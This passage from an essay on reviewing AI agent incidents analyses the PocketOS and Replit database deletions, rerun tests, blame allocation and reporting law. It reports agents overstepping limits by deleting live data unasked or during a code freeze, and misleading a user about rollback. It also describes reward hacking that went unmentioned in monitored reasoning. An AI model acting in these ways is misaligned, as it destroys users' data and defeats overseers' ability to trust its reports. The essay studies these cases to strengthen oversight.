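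By the earlier rule for when to check, the agent should have asked the founder first. The calculation assumes that he would have taken ten minutes to reply, that his reply would have exposed the mistake nine times out of ten, and that the harm was a 30-hour outage. It also treats an hour's delay to the test work as being as bad as an hour's outage, which is generous to the agent. Asking was then worthwhile if the chance of hitting live data was above 10 ÷ (0.9 × 1,800), or about 0.6%. An agent that had not looked up what the volume held could hardly have been confident that the chance was lower than that.

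Lemkin's case needs no such calculation, because the freeze instruction already prohibited changes. If that instruction was still in the text the agent received, the agent's decision was bad even though Lemkin got the data back.

Reviewers should also save the documentation as it was on the day of the incident. Railway changed how deletion works within a week of the incident, so anyone who reads its current guidance may conclude that the agent had little reason for caution. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports link to archived versions of such pages.

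### Running the decision again

A reviewer can have an AI agent repeat a decision many times under nearly the same conditions, with no memory of the other attempts, which is impossible with a human pilot. The reviewer restores a copy of the system, gives the model the text it had just before the decision, and lets it continue. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording random seeds so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Reusing the original seed may only reproduce the original action, so a reviewer who wants to know how typical that action was should use new seeds.

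| Deletions in 100 reruns | Range for the true rate (95% confidence) | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% to 7% | Limit the damage that one lapse can do |
| 50 | 40% to 60% | Clearer instructions or a compulsory check |
| 95 | 89% to 98% | Retrain the model or take away the permission |

These rates don't show whether the decision was good, since an agent can make the same bad decision every time. A low rate isn't always reassuring either, since many copies of the agent may reach the same point.

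Where the reruns start also matters. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 95 of 100 reruns that start after it has found the token, but looks for a token in only two of 100 that start earlier. The search was then the unusual decision, and a reviewer who replayed only the last command would miss it.

A faithful rerun can be hard to arrange. The developer may have withdrawn the model. In the PocketOS case, someone would also have to recreate Railway's old system, because the live one no longer deletes volumes immediately. A newer model is a poor replacement because its training text may include news reports of how the incident ended.

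### Whom to compare the agent with

In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the psychologist James Reason recommended a simple substitution test from aviation, devised by Neil Johnston. The reviewer imagines replacing the person involved with someone of similar training and experience, and asks whether the substitute would probably have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blaming the individual achieves little, and the reviewer should look for faults in the system.

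The substitution test is stricter than the reasonable commander test. Suppose a reviewer describes the agent's situation to 20 competent engineers, and three of them say they would delete the volume without asking. The agent's decision to delete it passes the reasonable commander test, because a competent person could have made the same decision, but it fails the substitution test, because most of the engineers would have done something else.

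Another copy of the same model is a poor standard for judging an agent's decision. It will share any systematic fault, so the worst habits would be the most likely to pass review. A reviewer could compare the agent with models from other developers, but they may have learned similar habits from similar training. Human engineers are more independent, but an agent should be expected to find more information than they would, because it can read a manual in seconds.

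Regulators of self-driving cars have also had to choose which drivers to compare them with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But the standard covers the vehicles' overall safety and does not settle whether a car acted well in a particular collision.

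Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a method that comes closer to judging single events. Its engineers modeled a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict, and put this model into simulations of real fatal crashes. In a 2022 study by the company, the reference driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions in which it had to respond to somebody else's mistake, while Waymo's software avoided 75%. More than a third of these collisions were unavoidable even for a driver who was always attentive, so a car that failed to avoid one of those would not necessarily have shown poor judgment.

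Waymo's driver model mainly describes how quickly a driver reacts, which is easier to specify than good judgment about databases. A reference engineer for deletions might identify what the command will destroy, look for a backup stored elsewhere, and ask the owner if either is unclear. Developers could build an agent that follows this procedure and run it through each incident. Like Waymo's model, the agent would be a proposal, and it would need testing on ordinary work to make sure it doesn't ask for permission so often that nobody would use it.

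### Hiding the result and dividing responsibility

Hiding the outcome from reviewers works better than telling them to ignore it, so the log they see should end just before the decision takes effect. Whoever prepares the file should also remove the incident's title and anything the agent wrote afterwards. Reviewers should receive the file mixed in with perhaps nine similar decisions that turned out well, so that they can't easily guess the outcome. Famous cases are difficult to disguise, because most engineers who read about a rental company, a token and a deleted volume will recognise PocketOS.

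Once reviewers have rated the agent's decision, the same questions apply to the people and companies around it. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the influence of the organisation. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents, separating the agent's errors from the circumstances of the task and from choices in the system's design.

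| Party | Its own decision | What it knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Deleting a volume unasked | It could have looked up the volume or asked |
| PocketOS | Leaving the token within reach, with no recent backup elsewhere | Railway's documentation warned about the backups |
| Railway | Letting a command delete a volume at once | Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo the same action |
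| Cursor | Relying on safeguards that did not stop the command | Crane lists earlier complaints that its agents ignored instructions |
| Anthropic | Releasing a model that would take this step | Tests could have estimated how often it would |

A token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion, a recent backup stored elsewhere or one question from the agent would each have prevented most of the harm, so every party can truthfully say that someone else could have stopped it. A more useful question is who could have done so easily with the information they had. Railway does badly by this measure, because its dashboard already delayed deletions, which shows that it understood the risk. In its defence, customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect immediately.

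PocketOS's share of the responsibility depends partly on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted, which is disputed. Crane, the founder, writes that they could not and that nothing warned him this one could delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. If the choice wasn't obvious, Crane's mistake about the token was understandable. The lack of a recent backup elsewhere is harder to excuse.

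The Replit case is simpler because one company supplied both the agent and the platform. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune, Replit then separated test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes protect users even if the model keeps making the same mistake.

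Many software companies try to keep blame out of incident reviews. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption encourages people to describe their mistakes openly. But it is a poor starting point for judging an AI agent, because reviewers need to find out whether the agent did the right thing with the information it had.

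Aviation uses a stricter version, called just culture. A 2014 European Union regulation protects people from punishment for decisions in line with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. The engineers who set up an agent should have the same protection, or they may stop keeping the logs that the review depends on.

### What takes the place of honest belief

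A commander has to have grounds for an attack and believe in them. It is unclear what the equivalent of that belief would be for a model. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, but stress that these labels describe behaviour and don't imply a human-like state of mind.

A reviewer could drop the honesty requirement and ask only whether the decision was reasonable. That would be enough for PocketOS, since the information available did not justify the deletion whatever the model "believed". It would not be enough for an agent that gives a sound reason but acts on a different one. Suppose an agent writes that a check is unnecessary because the database is only a test copy, but it would have skipped the check on any database because its training rewarded speed. Skipping the check may be reasonable this time, but the agent may later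 skip one that is needed.

Both agents explained their actions afterward, and the press gave those explanations a lot of attention. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not verified this. Crane presents the statement as a confession, but the agent wrote it on request, after the result was known. A model asked why it did something terrible can write a plausible account whether or not the account is true. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback, which was easy to test, so its claim to have panicked deserves little weight.

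Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is much better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because it cannot contain hindsight and sometimes includes an explicit plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that wrote about skipping tests to cheat an evaluation. They also cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer.

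Training can make the mismatch worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
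| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of hacks rose by about 26%, the number that the model did not mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1). The penalty probably caused this silence, because in a comparable run where it could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

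These figures affect how much a reviewer can infer from reasoning that doesn't mention hacking. Suppose half of a set of suspicious runs were hacks, and honest runs never mention hacking. A suspicious run with no mention of hacking would then have had a 10% chance of being a hack at the start of Google's training run and a 27% chance by the end. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer whether training ever penalised the reasoning. Even if it didn't, the reviewer should not treat the lack of any mention as proof that a run was honest, since the reasoning already failed to mention one hack in nine at the start.

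Aviation regulators face a similar problem with human pilots. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Punishing pilots for what they disclose would be more likely to reduce the number of reports than the number of mistakes.

A reviewer can also test a stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. Suppose an agent writes that it may delete a volume because the label says "staging". The reviewer reruns the decision 100 times with that label and 100 times with the label "production":

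| Label on the volume | Deletions if the label matters | Deletions if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | 90 | 90 |
| Production | 3 | 88 |

In the middle column, the agent was acting on the label, so the reviewer can ask whether relying on it was reasonable. In the right-hand column, the stated reason made almost no difference. This test seems the best available substitute for honest belief, because it is based on what the agent does rather than what it writes about itself. It is still a proposal, and changing one label can leave the rest of the text inconsistent. A model that detects the inconsistency may behave differently because it treats the situation as a test.

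### Lucky escapes

All six steps require someone to open a review, and most reviews are opened because something was harmed. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 migrations without a backup. In 1,000 of them, a log file it has read shows a 1 in 100 risk of losing the database, so skipping the backup is a bad decision. In the other 9,000, the risk is 1 in 1,000, and skipping the backup is a good decision. On average, the agent destroys ten databases through bad decisions and nine through good ones.

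| Which runs get a review | Runs reviewed | Bad decisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Every run that lost a database | 19 | 10 |
| A random 2% of runs | 200 | 20 |
| Every run that skipped a backup at a risk of 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Reviewing only the losses misses 990 of the 1,000 bad decisions, and almost half of the decisions reviewed were sound. A random sample takes more work for each bad decision found, but it also shows how common they are, here about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. The last method finds all the bad decisions, but only if someone has thought of the pattern and a program can search the logs for it.

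Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. People are most likely to report incidents that harm them, so if an agent deletes a database that happens to be empty, the mistake may go unnoticed.

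An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives the example of a commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner country's AI, and no procedure to follow. The commander improvises some checks and approves the strike, which goes as planned. The article concludes that the commander was "lucky" to have invented the right process. It proposes that units keep a review record for AI-derived strikes, naming the model, its stated confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. The use of AI, rather than civilian harm, would trigger the record, so it would include strikes that went well.

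Collecting more cases adds to reviewers' work, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who sort them. A company could reasonably let software screen every irreversible action and have people read only a sample, plus the cases in which the agent skipped a check it should have made.

### What has to be reported

Common definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must actually occur. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD requires actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to it a hazard. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) labels the deletion an incident because it directly harmed the company and its customers. If Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions had already been in place and someone had cancelled this one in time, the same decision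 would probably have counted as a hazard at most.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the largest AI models, requires them to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
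- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone suffers harm. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act originally used thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the amended version adopts California's definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers.

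Neither deletion seems to meet any of the four conditions. Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was far below the threshold. The Replit agent misled Lemkin about the rollback, but he was its user, not the model's developer, and nothing suggests a catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property, but its definition also depends mainly on harm that has already happened.

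High thresholds make sense for a reporting duty backed by fines, since a regulator could not investigate every lost database. But with such thresholds, the authorities will learn little from these reports about ordinary bad decisions, which are common enough to study. A confidential system like NASA's could collect reports of those decisions, including ones that did no damage. Ezell and colleagues note that no secure system for sharing such detailed records exists yet, and that companies unsure of their legal liability have a reason not to create them.
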